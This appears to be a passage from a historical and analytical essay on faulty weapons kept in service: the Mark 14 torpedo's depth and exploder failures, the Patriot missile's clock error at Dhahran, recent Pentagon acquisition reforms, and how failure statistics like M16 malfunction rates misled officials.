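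Masking excuses the Bureau less than it seems to, because one fault hides another only in combat or in tests of the whole weapon at once. An engineer can test a firing pin without knowing how deep the torpedo runs. Matthews points out that Newport could have dropped a dummy warhead from a crane, at a height that matched the force of a real hit, without using up a torpedo. Submariners at Pearl Harbor did this in 1943. Masking explains well why the fleet needed 21 months to find all the faults, but not why Newport had failed to find them in the preceding decade.

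### Why peacetime tests stayed unrealistic

Money was the most obvious reason the Navy did so little live testing. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter plane without its engine. The Naval Undersea Museum puts Newport's annual research budget at about $50,000 and the combined development cost of the submarine, destroyer and aircraft torpedoes at $200,000. Blowing up a few Mark 14s would have used a large part of a year's research budget. The Navy also feared running down its small stock.

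The Navy arranged its trials to get every torpedo back. In place of the warhead, a test torpedo carried an exercise head full of liquid, which was expelled at the end of the run so that the torpedo would float. The exercise head originally matched the warhead in weight, but the Bureau did not change it when it added explosive to the warhead. Newport was therefore testing a lighter torpedo than the one it issued, and even a perfect depth recorder would have missed the part of the depth error caused by the heavier warhead. Newport also usually fired its test torpedoes from barges instead of submarines.

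Fleet exercises were no better as a check. To avoid damaging the target ship or the torpedo, crews set practice shots to pass under the ship, and nobody measured how far under. The Bureau relied on Newport to check the depth, which Newport did with its own recorder. When the destroyer command reported deep running in 1938, the Bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance and rough handling.

Secrecy kept the people most likely to notice a problem away from the magnetic exploder. The Bureau feared that foreign navies would redesign their ships if they learned of the device, so it issued a lookalike, the Mark 5, without the magnetic part. A small group at Newport assembled and tested the real one in isolation. The fleet began to receive it only in 1941, and even then only commanding officers and torpedo officers could read the manual, not the enlisted men who maintained the device. Britain,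 Germany and Italy already had magnetic exploders. The fleet habitually fired under its targets, which was useless for checking depth but would have tested the magnetic exploder many times if ships had been allowed to carry it.

Milford also cites Newport's isolation from other engineers. After 1923 Newport had a monopoly on American torpedoes, which New England politicians and unions defended to protect jobs. Secrecy did not require this isolation. The Navy shared its equally secret work on radar with the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1937, and the Bureau of Ordnance itself brought in three companies to help design gunnery computers.

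Japan's navy tested its torpedoes realistically, firing live ones at target ships. It spent from the early 1920s until 1935 perfecting a torpedo that ran on oxygen, despite several accidental explosions. Cox credits that testing for the reliability of Japanese torpedoes. The comparison supports the Bureau's explanation, because it suggests that live trials would have exposed the Mark 14's faults too.

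### The fleet's own tests

By the middle of 1942 submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes with few results. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines based in western Australia, decided to measure how deep the torpedoes ran himself. He bought 500 feet of net from a fisherman and moored it at Frenchman's Bay, near Albany. His men took a Mark 14 torpedo from the submarine Skipjack and replaced its warhead with an exercise head. They filled the head with calcium chloride solution, which is heavier than water, to match the warhead's weight.

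On June 20 a submarine fired this torpedo at the net from about 850 yards, with the depth set at 10 feet. Divers found the hole 25 feet down. Two more shots the next day ran 8 and 11 feet too deep.

The Bureau objected that the exercise head was shorter than a warhead, which would have upset the torpedo's balance. The objection was technically fair, so Lockwood lengthened the head, fired again and got the same result. The Bureau then gave the problem to Commander James King, whom it had called out of retirement. King fired Mark 14s from submarines instead of barges, again into nets, and got the same result as Lockwood.

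The dud tests came a year later, after the submarine Tinosa fired torpedo after torpedo at a stationary tanker in July 1943 and nearly all failed to explode. Lockwood, by now commanding the Pacific Fleet's submarines from Pearl Harbor, had live torpedoes fired at the underwater cliffs of Kahoolawe, an uninhabited Hawaiian island. Matthews dates the firing to August 31. He and HistoryNet count three shots, the third a dud. A separate Naval Submarine League account and the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, by a former commander of American submarine forces, count two shots and one dud. All four agree that the Navy recovered the dud and took it apart. The exploder had released the firing pin, but the pin had not hit the cap hard enough.

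To reproduce the failure in a controlled test, Lockwood's men filled warheads with cinder concrete, fitted them with real exploders, and dropped them from a crane onto steel plates in an empty dry dock. Seven of the first ten exploders failed. When the plate was tilted at 45 degrees, the failure rate fell by half, and at a steeper tilt every exploder worked.

*Torpedoes* gives the height of the drop as 900 feet, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 90, the figure in the other detailed accounts. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, almost exactly the speed of a Mark 14. From 900 feet it would land at more than 140 knots, and the testers would have learned little about a torpedo hit.

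Lockwood told his captains to fire at an angle instead of taking the square shots that the textbooks recommended. The Pearl Harbor workshops made lighter firing pins, which pressed less heavily on their guides. The submarine Halibut repeated the cliff test with the new pins, and six of seven torpedoes exploded. These tests were small, and another ten drops could easily have given a rate of 50 or 90 percent instead of 70. The more convincing evidence is that the exploders that failed in the drop tests had the same stuck pin as the dud from the cliff test.

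### When the Bureau accepted each fault

The Bureau's own tests had shown a sign of every fault before the United States entered the war. The table lists those early signs separately from wartime confirmation and official acceptance.

| Fault | Sign at Newport before the war | Wartime evidence | Acceptance by the Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep running | October 1941: trials suggest an error of four feet | June 20, 1942: net firings confirm a much larger error | April 29, 1942, for four feet; August 1, 1942, for ten feet |
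| Prematures | 1939: trials produce unexplained early explosions | From August 1942: crews report prematures | Late 1942, by ordering a redesign; April 27, 1943, by warning of prematures at shallow settings |
| Duds | Late 1930s: firing pins strike too weakly in plate tests | August 1943: cliff and drop tests confirm the cause | Late 1942, in part, by recommending a stronger spring; after the August 1943 tests, by adopting a lighter pin |

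The estimate that the torpedoes ran four feet too deep did a lot of harm. Newport's trials in October 1941 had suggested it, but the Bureau did not tell the submarine commands. After the Bureau's chief ordered new trials in February and March 1942, Newport confirmed the figure and blamed the light exercise heads. This explanation was convincing because the heads did cause some of the error, and the investigation stopped before anyone found the misplaced pressure sensor. The Bureau also argued that four feet hardly mattered against a large warship, and that the magnetic exploder would detonate any torpedo that passed under a smaller one.

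Once the faults were accepted, some were repaired faster than others. Crews could correct the ten-foot error immediately by choosing a shallower setting, although the Navy did not begin moving the pressure sensor until the second half of 1943. The Bureau proposed a series of adjustments to stop the premature explosions, but the Pacific Fleet ended the argument by ordering the magnetic feature switched off. That order was probably given on June 24, 1943, rather than July 24, the date in *Torpedoes*. Milford, Cox and the Naval Submarine League's account all give June 24, and the League's account adds that the Bureau wrote the next day to ask why. The lighter firing pins went to sea on September 30, when the submarine Barb left Pearl Harbor with 20 modified torpedoes, and by the middle of October every departing submarine had them.

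### The submariners' objection

In his history of the submarine war, Clay Blair wrote that the fleet "always" had to overcome stubborn opposition, a charge that applies to all three faults. A good deal of evidence supports him.

In late January 1942 the Bureau sent a team under a Lieutenant Commander Walker to Pearl Harbor to investigate the complaints. Blair's book quotes a staff officer who went through the inspection, and Matthews reprints the passage. While the officer was preparing a torpedo, Walker interrupted him, made some checks and told him to lock the gyroscope that steered it. The officer saw that Walker had turned the gyroscope backward, which would have sent the torpedo off course. The officer recalled that Walker pointed out no mistakes by the crew, yet his report blamed the crews for everything. The team did not test any torpedoes. This is one side's recollection of a quarrel,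 but the Bureau did go on insisting that the Mark 14 ran at its set depth.

Relations were still bad in 1943, when Lockwood told a Washington conference that if the Bureau could not supply torpedoes that exploded, it should have someone design a boat hook for ripping the plates off enemy ships. According to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, angrily suggested that Lockwood had come to discredit the Bureau. By then, some captains had lost their commands for supposed incompetence or timidity. The Naval History and Heritage Command, which Cox directed, calls the Bureau's conduct one of the worst attempts at "blame shifting" in the Navy's history.

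The Bureau was also warned from outside the fleet that the exploder was being poorly tested. When Newport reported unexplained premature explosions in 1939, the Bureau sent a physicist to investigate. In about a week he and his assistants found four causes, and he reported that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau's chief ordered corrections, but they proved inadequate.

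### What the Bureau could answer

Blair's "always" is too strong. His claim holds for deep running, where the Bureau rejected a sound test, though only about six weeks passed between Lockwood's first net firing and the official correction. The Bureau accepted that premature explosions were a fault but disputed the remedy, because it still believed in magnetic explosions. It put up little resistance over duds. While the submariners were dropping warheads at Pearl Harbor, the Bureau was firing torpedoes at armor plates in Chesapeake Bay, and it reached the same diagnosis. It then endorsed the submariners' lighter pin and combined it with its own stronger spring.

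Milford, though harsh on Newport, makes a similar correction. In 1995 a well-known submariner wrote that the fleet had solved all three problems without help from Newport or Washington. Milford calls this an overstatement that shows how long the bitterness lasted. He also notes that the German navy had almost the same faults, in depth control, magnetic exploders and contact exploders, and that its shore establishment responded in many of the same ways. Grand Admiral Erich Raeder had four senior officers court-martialed. Two enemy navies made much the same mistakes, so the character of the people at Newport cannot be the whole explanation.

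*Damn the torpedoes*, a study from Montana State University, goes further. It draws on sociologists and historians of science, including Thomas Kuhn and Bruno Latour, to argue that the command's denial was inevitable and that theories of how people build technical knowledge can predict each response. The argument has some merit, since an engineer has to trust some instrument, and the readings from Newport's matched the torpedo's. But "inevitable" goes too far, because the physicist who examined the same exploder and trials in 1939 saw within days that the trials were inadequate.

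The early signs in the table are the main problem for the view that poor tests hid the faults. Newport's tests revealed something wrong each time, and each time Newport or the Bureau found a plausible cause, applied a remedy and did not test the result under harder conditions. The stronger spring worked at the old speed, the four-foot correction accounted for the light heads, and the 1939 repairs dealt with the four causes the physicist had named. Poor testing made large faults look small and fixable. Matthews blames the Bureau severely but doubts that it realized how inaccurate its tests were or how much testing it needed.

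Blandy came to a similar judgment about his own organization. He wrote in a directive to Newport that much of the work under way after a year and a half of war should have been done years earlier, even on peacetime budgets. As far as the Bureau's records showed, nobody there or at Newport had questioned a design that had not been realistically tested. This, he wrote, "reflects discredit upon both the Bureau of Ordnance and the Naval Torpedo Station". Matthews dates the directive to early 1944, but its reference to "more than a year and a half of war" fits mid-1943 better. So does its place in *Torpedoes*, where it appears before the Bureau's renewed work on the magnetic exploder that fall.

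The directive also permanently barred the Navy from adopting a torpedo device as standard until it had tested the device under conditions "simulating as nearly as possible those which will be encountered in battle". It did not require the Bureau to retest a weapon already in service when users reported failures, or to change the weapon's settings or suspend its use while the Bureau looked for the cause.

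## The view that a faulty weapon was better than none

Blandy's directive set out how the Navy should test new torpedo devices, but captains already at sea with Mark 14s had to decide what to fire while Newport looked for the cause of the failures. People who defend keeping a faulty weapon in service usually start from the captains' position. They can concede that the design office was stubborn and tested poorly, and still hold that a commander was right to keep using the weapon because he had no better one.

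### The commander's comparison

A critic tends to compare a faulty weapon with the one its makers promised. A commander compares it with the fallback, which is whatever the force will use instead. Three quantities matter for each option: the chance that it works when needed, the value of success, and the harm it is likely to cause by itself, for example through accidents. They combine like this:

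*worth of an option = (chance of working × value if it works) − expected harm*

The commander should keep the faulty weapon as long as it is worth more than the fallback.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base faces an attack that would kill 100 people. The faulty weapon stops such an attack 30 percent of the time, and its malfunctions kill five people on average, so it saves 25 lives on balance (0.30 × 100 − 5). The fallback is a siren and some shelters, which harm nobody and have a 10 percent chance of preventing the deaths, so they save 10 lives on average. The commander should keep the weapon even though it fails seven times in ten. A sound weapon that worked 90 percent of the time would save far more lives, but the commander doesn't have one. If the faulty weapon's chance of working turned out to be below 15 percent, the shelters would be the better choice.

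Under this formula, the same fault can justify halting a weapon's use in peacetime but not in war. With no attack to stop, success has little value, so the decision depends mainly on the expected harm. In battle, the value of success can outweigh the risk of an occasional accident. The U.S. Army's combat exception to its safety messages follows this logic.

To judge well whether a faulty weapon is better than none, a commander has to know roughly how often it works and consider every option, including using it differently. The Army's use of the Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War is the strongest case for keeping a faulty weapon, but the Army fell short on both points.

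### The only defense against Scuds

Engineers designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe. In the 1980s the Army gave it some ability to stop ballistic missiles, first with new software and then with a new missile, the PAC-2, which had a faster fuse and a warhead that threw larger fragments. This work was unfinished when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly farther, which made them faster than the Soviet missiles the Army had prepared for. Davis, a director at the GAO, put the Iraqi version at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second and the Soviet one at 5,200 to 5,900 in testimony to Congress (*Operation Desert Storm*, 1992). At the time of the invasion, Patriot could not engage the Iraqi missile at all, and the Army owned three PAC-2s.

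The Army and its contractors changed the software in less than a week, in time for the first units sent to the Gulf. By the end of January 1991, about 600 PAC-2 missiles were in the region. The Army kept correcting the software during the fighting, six times in all according to the GAO. If it had insisted on a finished, fully tested system, its troops and the cities behind them would have had no missile defense when the Scud attacks began.

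The main alternative to the Patriot was to destroy the Scud launchers on the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992), U.S. aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets. A mobile launcher could be five miles from its firing point within ten minutes, which left pilots about 78 square miles to search. United Nations inspectors later found no hard evidence that the air attacks had destroyed any mobile launchers. The attacks may still have hampered the crews, since Iraqi launches fell from five a day in the first ten days to slightly more than one a day afterward. But aircraft could not stop a Scud already in flight. A British officer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Patriots Apparently Doing Flawlessly but Saudis Silent*, "Your Patriots are all we have to stop these things."

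Success was also unusually valuable because Iraq fired 42 missiles at Israel, hoping to provoke it into joining the war, and the Bush administration was working to keep it out. Six Patriot batteries in Israel, four with American crews, were part of that effort. The Pentagon's postwar study credited Patriot with giving people in the targeted areas confidence, which did not depend entirely on whether it hit the missiles.

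### How often Patriot worked

The Patriot may have hit very few Scuds. Official estimates of the share destroyed fell from 100 percent during the war to 96, 80, 70 and finally 52 percent, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*. The Army had high confidence in only 25 percent. The committee thought there was a strong case for about 9 percent. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), which followed Davis's testimony, also found strong evidence in about 9 percent of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16. Israel's wartime defense minister and its military chief of staff are among those who say in Deseret News' *Israelis Say Patriots Intercepted Almost No Scuds* (1993) that Patriots intercepted one Scud or none.

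The experts who testified to the committee disagreed about what television footage could prove. Theodore Postol of MIT studied about 25 attempted intercepts and judged that all but two to four had missed by hundreds of meters or more. Peter Zimmerman, a defense analyst, answered that a Scud travels 35 meters between one video frame and the next, so the film would always show Patriot exploding too late. That is a fair objection to using the film to judge close cases, but a 35-meter error cannot explain misses of hundreds of meters.

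Even with the critics' lower figures, the argument for keeping Patriot holds if Patriot itself did little harm, because a 9 percent chance of stopping a missile is better than almost none. It seems to have done little harm in this war. At least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots flew at debris or false targets, and one flew at an allied aircraft without hurting anyone. The lack of harm was partly luck, since Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

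The low figures cast more doubt on the idea that commanders were weighing the odds. Commanders believed that Patriot almost never failed, because its computer recorded a "probable kill" whenever a missile exploded near the Scud's calculated position. A crew that believes this has little reason to look for faults. American commanders had declined to use data recorders, which would have given them better information. Israeli commanders attached the recorders, and the recordings revealed the clock fault.

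### How the clock went wrong

After Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The radar then processed signals only from that region, called the range gate. If the object was there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. If the gate was in the wrong place, the computer lost the Scud and the battery did not fire.

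The system's clock counted tenths of a second from the last time the crew started the computer. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its binary digits run on without end (0.000110011001100…). Patriot's computer had 24-bit registers, so it cut off the digits that did not fit.

Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), or about 0.0999999046. Each tick therefore came out short by about 0.0000000954 seconds, roughly one part in a million. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times:

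*3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds*

A Scud covers a lot of ground in a third of a second. The GAO calculated how far the range gate moved from the target as the error grew:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

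Patriot lost a Scud once its range gate had shifted by 50 percent, after about 20 hours. After 100 hours the shift was five times as large. This time limit depends on the missile's speed. The GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 meters per second, which fits the speeds Davis gave Congress. Florida State University's *patriot*, a worked example of the same error, uses 1,676 meters per second and gets a limit of 24 hours.

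Rounding does not fully explain the failure. The computer needed only the time between two radar pulses, and if it had rounded both times in the same way, subtracting one from the other would have cancelled nearly all of the error. Skeel found that during the Gulf deployment, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting clock time to help Patriot cope with fast missiles. The program needed the new conversion in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole accumulated error remained.

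Wartime software corrections gave Patriot what ability it had against Iraqi Scuds, but on Skeel's account an incomplete correction also made a harmless rounding error dangerous. That risk does not show that the Army should have left the software alone, because the original version could not engage these missiles, but it does mean that someone needed to check how the corrected system behaved over several days of continuous running. The Army ran such an endurance test after the war.

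### From the Israeli data to the attack

The Israeli data showed that the range gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running. The Patriot Project Office, the design office in this case, received the data on February 11, 1991, and released corrected software five days later.

On February 21, the Army warned Patriot users about "very long run times." Army officials told the GAO that they did not specify a number of hours because they had assumed no unit would run a battery long enough to lose its targets.

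Alpha Battery, which protected the air base at Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud that killed 28 soldiers arrived on February 25. Its crew must have last started the computer on about February 21, around the day of the message. After about 20 hours the battery could no longer track a Scud, so for roughly the last 80 hours it could not defend the base, and its crew did not know. According to the GAO, the corrected software arrived the next day.

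The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on internal Army documents that the Associated Press obtained, differs from the GAO's account on two points. It reports that the new software reached Saudi Arabia on February 24 but nobody installed it in Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack, and that the Army sent operators no alert bulletins. The dates can be reconciled if the tape took two days to get from its arrival point to Dhahran, and the GAO blames the delay on arranging air and ground transport in wartime. The accounts conflict more directly on the warning, but the GAO is probably right that one went out, because it had longer to investigate and gives the message's date and content. In both accounts, the crew had no usable limit on how long to run the system.

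### What a restart would have cost

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds, set the clock back to zero and removed the error. A crew that restarted every eight hours would have lost at most four and a half minutes of cover a day, so the chance that the system was off when a Scud arrived at a random moment would have been about one in 320. The Army had already accepted much longer gaps, because each software change required a shutdown of at least one to two hours, and one hour is as long as 40 restarts of 90 seconds each.

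The argument from operational pressure therefore justifies less than it first seems to. It gives a good reason for keeping Patriot at Dhahran, but no reason for running it without a time limit. A commander choosing only between Patriot as it was and no Patriot would choose Patriot, but the Army could also have kept the system and ordered crews to restart it every few hours. That would have been the mildest kind of partial stop, and by the formula it was better than either alternative because it offered a far higher chance of working with almost no drawback.

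The Project Office also had the information it needed to set a limit. The Israeli data showed a shift of 20 percent in eight hours, or 2.5 percent an hour, which would reach 50 percent in 20 hours. The office did not do this calculation.

Army officials had some excuse. Patriot's designers expected crews to move their batteries often and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, to shut the computers down for maintenance every 14 hours. By then the gate would have shifted by about 35 percent, and the system would still have tracked a Scud. On that assumption the fault was minor, and technicians ranked it below other improvements. But in the Gulf, the Army had put its Patriots in mostly permanent positions. The Israeli recording was evidence that at least one unit ran its system for eight hours, and Army officials dismissed it as atypical.

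In *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Ding sees the misjudgment as a sign of distance between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the code. He argues that a better culture or structure within the Army could not have prevented the failure. His explanation fits the technicians' false picture of how crews worked, but it excuses too much of the Army's conduct in the last four days. One number in the message of February 21 would have been enough to prevent the failure, and the Army could have included it without reforming software development.

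Lieutenant General Ellis Parker of the Army staff conceded in a memo of June 14, 1991, that a restart would have reduced the chance of the error. The Army's public statement nine days earlier had not mentioned this. The leading explanation for the missing time limit is therefore a mistaken belief about how crews used the system, though the Army may also have been reluctant afterward to admit how simple the remedy had been. Neither has much to do with the pressure of Scud attacks.

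### The Pentagon's case for accepting more risk

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the Trump administration's name for the secretary of defense), applied similar reasoning to Pentagon weapons buying in a speech at the National War College on November 7, 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. Acquisition risk is the risk that a program buys something that falls short, and operational risk is the risk troops face in the field, including the danger of fighting without equipment they need.

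In *Hegseth at National War College*, Rev's transcript of the speech, Hegseth argued that an "85% solution" in soldiers' hands today is better than a perfect one that never gets through testing, since equipment still in development is no use to troops in danger. He said adversaries were fielding new weapons quickly, while the Pentagon could take more than 300 days to approve one requirements document, and by then the threat had often changed. He pointed to the MRAP, a mine-resistant vehicle that Defense Secretary Robert Gates got to troops quickly by going around the normal process, and said the whole system should move at that speed. The military could then improve a weapon in service toward 100 percent, with software updates as routine as a phone's. He called early and frequent testing essential at certain stages but objected to "testing for the sake of testing".

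The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, the plan behind the speech, gives the acquisition system a "mandate to accept more risk" and favors equipment that arrives faster even if it does not meet every requirement. It also calls for more testers, better test ranges, and fewer officials managing the tests.

The Patriot deployment of August 1990 supports much of this view. A rushed, incomplete system reached the Gulf in time because the Army did not wait for a better one. But an 85 percent solution does not necessarily work 85 percent of the time, because the missing part might be a feature that nobody uses or the one that matters on the worst day of the war. A Patriot 21 hours after its last restart could probably still follow an aircraft, because the error was smaller for slower targets, but it could not follow a Scud. Buying such a weapon can be sensible if its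 users know what it can't do, which requires someone to find that out and tell them.

A Council on Foreign Relations article agrees with Hegseth that falling behind is now a greater danger than overspending, but warns that the reforms will fail if they undermine testing. Hegseth had already cut the office that independently checks whether new weapons work. Military Times (2026) reports that in May 2025 he ordered its authorized civilian positions reduced from 126 to 30, although staffing had recovered to 45 by September. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been canceled. In an audit published in June 2026, GAO auditors found no weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault, but concluded that the cuts had made this more likely.

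## How much evidence was needed to know

If design offices kept faulty weapons in service to defend their own work, their officials must have had clear evidence and set it aside. If poor tests hid the faults, the evidence must have been ambiguous even to a competent engineer. The torpedo and rifle records contain enough numbers to check both explanations. Officials often had statistics that supported them, but the statistics were bad, and in most cases a cheap test would have shown this.

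### Mud on the torpedoes

In 1938 a destroyer command held battle practice off Coronado, California, and half of its torpedoes malfunctioned. Many surfaced with mud on their exercise heads, though the water was 90 feet deep. According to *Torpedoes*, the command and the Bureau of Ordnance exchanged heated letters, and the Bureau sent a torpedo officer to investigate. He found signs of poor maintenance and rough handling, and gave them more weight than the mud.

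He had some grounds for blaming poor upkeep. The fault that the fleet measured in 1942 made the Mark 14 run about ten feet too deep, which is not enough to put a torpedo on the bottom in 90 feet of water, so something worse had happened to the muddy torpedoes. The other half had seemed to work, and a fault in only some weapons of the same design often comes from poor upkeep.

But the mud proved that a torpedo could pass Newport's trials and then dive far below its setting. The obvious next step was to measure how deep the other half had run, and a few shots through a net would have given a rough answer. The Bureau did not order those shots, and it trusted Newport's procedures for three more years.

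### Two percent or ten percent

During the war, submarine crews and the Bureau disagreed about how many torpedoes exploded prematurely. The crews believed that about 10 percent did. The Bureau analyzed combat reports as they came in and concluded that the figure was no higher than 2 percent.

A simple count can usually separate two rates that far apart. Suppose the fleet decides to count prematures in its next 100 shots. If every shot has the same chance *p* of exploding early, and no shot affects another, the chance of exactly *k* prematures is

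*(number of ways to choose k shots out of 100) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ*

Adding up the chances of exactly six, seven, eight and so on gives the chance of six or more, which is about 1.5 percent if the Bureau's rate is right and about 94 percent if the crews' rate is right. Six prematures in 100 shots would therefore be strong evidence for the crews' rate. The table shows the results for other thresholds the fleet could choose.

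| Prematures in 100 shots | Chance if the true rate is 2 percent | Chance if the true rate is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 14.1% | 99.2% |
| 5 or more | 5.1% | 97.6% |
| 6 or more | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| 7 or more | 0.4% | 88.3% |

A lower threshold raises more false alarms about good weapons but misses fewer bad ones. The threshold has to be set before the count starts, or each side will choose the number that suits it. The sample also has to be large enough to tell good weapons from bad ones. With 20 shots and a threshold of two prematures, a weapon with a 2 percent premature rate would fail 6 percent of the time, but one with a 10 percent rate would pass 39 percent of the time.

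By the middle of 1943, submarines from Pearl Harbor had fired more than 1,800 torpedoes, enough to tell a 2 percent rate of premature explosions (about 36) from a 10 percent rate (about 180). The argument lasted because the two sides were counting different things. A captain at the periscope could mistake a premature explosion for a hit. If the true rate was 10 percent and captains recognized only one premature explosion in five, their reports would show 2 percent, and the other 8 percent would be recorded as hits.

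Some captains also falsified the record. The Navy had ordered them to use the magnetic exploder, but according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, many switched it off once they were out of sight of land. They then had to hit the hull directly, which took more torpedoes. Cox writes that some of them exaggerated the size of their targets to justify the extra shots. Any hits they made this way would have counted as evidence that the magnetic exploder worked, even though it was switched off.

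After the war, researchers could check submarine captains' claims against Japanese records, as John Alden, a retired officer who had made three war patrols, did in an article for the Naval Submarine League. Captains had claimed success in 2,668 of 4,243 torpedo attacks, or 63 percent. Alden found that 971 of the claimed successes were misses and that about 116 claimed misses had done damage, which lowers the rate to 43 percent. Captains who claimed to have damaged a ship without sinking it were wrong about two-thirds of the time, often because they had heard an explosion but seen nothing. Alden blames both the torpedoes and the captains' optimism.

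The Bureau relied on reports that made its torpedoes look better than they were, and the people who complained about the torpedoes had written those reports. The best evidence came from decoded Japanese radio messages. Cox says that Admiral Lockwood used messages describing early explosions, along with his captains' reports, when he asked permission to switch off the magnetic exploders. Alden writes that the Navy kept the messages so secret that even the analysts who compiled its attack statistics apparently never saw them.

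### Nine failures in 1,800 shots

The official figures on duds were even more misleading. In mid-1943 the Pacific submarine command reported nine contact exploder failures and more than 600 hits in more than 1,800 shots. *Torpedoes* concedes that the report was inaccurate but points out that the Bureau had received it from the command.

Nine reported duds in 1,800 torpedoes fired is half a percent, but a torpedo that misses doesn't test its contact exploder. Measured against hits, the rate is about 1.5 percent. Even that is too low, because the magnetic feature set off many of the torpedoes that exploded, so their firing pins were never tested on impact. A captain could also mistake a dud for a miss, especially at night. *Torpedoes* reports that submarines made 40 percent of their attacks at periscope depth between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m., when it was hard to judge a target's speed or see what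 a shot had done.

On July 24, 1943, the submarine Tinosa, under Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit, attacked the Tonan Maru No. 3, a whaling factory ship of about 19,000 tons that the Japanese had converted into a tanker. The accounts differ on the number of shots:

- *Torpedoes* counts 15 torpedoes and 12 claimed hits, with explosions only from the first two groups.
- Pacific Wrecks (1943), a history site's chronicle of the Pacific war, also counts 15, with 13 hits and two explosions.
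- The Naval Submarine League's account mentions only eight, which Daspit fired squarely at the stopped ship from 850 yards.
- Matthews describes groups of four, two and twelve, for a total of 18. This version comes from a television documentary and garbles the names of both the submarine and its captain.
- NavSource, a site on naval ships, says that none of the first four torpedoes exploded, which agrees with Matthews but not with *Torpedoes*.

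In every account that covers the whole attack, the ship was lying still and a long series of torpedoes hit it without exploding. Daspit saw about as many contact failures in one morning as the official count had recorded in more than 1,800 shots.

If only 1.5 percent of hits were duds, the chance of eight duds in a row would be less than one in 100 trillion. Even if half were duds, it would be one in 256. Either nearly every torpedo failed when it hit a ship this way, or Tinosa had a bad batch. Daspit had saved one torpedo for examination, and the base found it in good condition. Within a month the submarine Haddock damaged a 10,500-ton tanker with two hits, then fired 11 more torpedoes at it in three attacks without an explosion. After similar failures on a second submarine, a bad batch was no longer a likely explanation.

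### When good shooting gave worse results

The formula for counting premature explosions assumes that every shot has the same chance of failing and that shots are independent. Neither was true of the Mark 14. Its firing pin jammed on square hits and usually worked on glancing ones, so the chance of a dud depended on how well the captain had aimed.

A captain with better aim could get fewer explosions. Suppose two captains each fire 100 torpedoes with the magnetic feature switched off. The first hits with 80, all square, and the second hits with 50, all at about 45 degrees. The failure rate in the Pearl Harbor drop tests was 70 percent for square hits and about half that at 45 degrees. At those rates, the first captain gets 24 explosions and the second gets about 32.

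The Bureau took the wide gap between captains' reported hit rates as a sign of human error, and the captains joked that it defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss." Skill surely explains part of the gap, but with this exploder nobody could tell from the totals how much.

Premature explosions were not independent either. They were more common at shallow depth settings and in some magnetic latitudes, so one submarine could have several on a patrol while another had none. Matthews reports that the Navy measured the magnetic field of the cruiser Indianapolis at the equator in the early 1930s. The Navy had therefore considered that location might matter, but it did not then test the exploder there with live shots.

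Clustered failures make the threshold less reliable. Six premature explosions in 100 shots are strong evidence of a defect if they come from many submarines. If all six come from one patrol, they may show only that one crew had set its torpedoes too shallow. The solution is to record the depth, angle and location of every shot and count failures separately for each set of conditions. A single average across all shots can make a fault that ruins most hits at right angles look minor.

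### From 296 to 12,400 rounds

The Army had the same problem with the M16 and much more data. In the spring of 1968 the Army's civilian procurement chief ordered a study of the rifle's reliability. *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation* (Bruno, Krause and colleagues, 1968) gathered results from five sources, which differed by a factor of about 40.

If a rifle malfunctions once every *m* rounds on average, and every round carries the same risk, the chance of at least one malfunction in 100 rounds is *1 − (1 − 1/m)¹⁰⁰*. The last column of the table applies this formula to their averages.

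| Source | Rounds per malfunction | Chance of a stoppage in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Field test in Panama | 296 | 29% |
| Firing tests at the factory | 1,922 | 5% |
| Troop training in the United States | 2,293 | 4% |
| Endurance tests at the factory | 3,040 | 3% |
| Reports from Southeast Asia | 12,400 | 0.8% |

A soldier who fires 100 rounds in a fight would expect a stoppage in almost one fight in three using the first figure, and in fewer than one in 100 using the last. Time's *Powder Pains* reports that the Army accepted one jam in 1,001 rounds. By that standard, the rifle failed in Panama and passed everywhere else.

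The highest reliability figure came from the war, where the rifle should have done worst. Bruno and colleagues thought units there had probably not reported all their malfunctions. A soldier who clears a jam under fire has little reason to fill out a form about it. Like the nine duds in 1,800 shots, the figure mostly measured how many failure reports reached the office.

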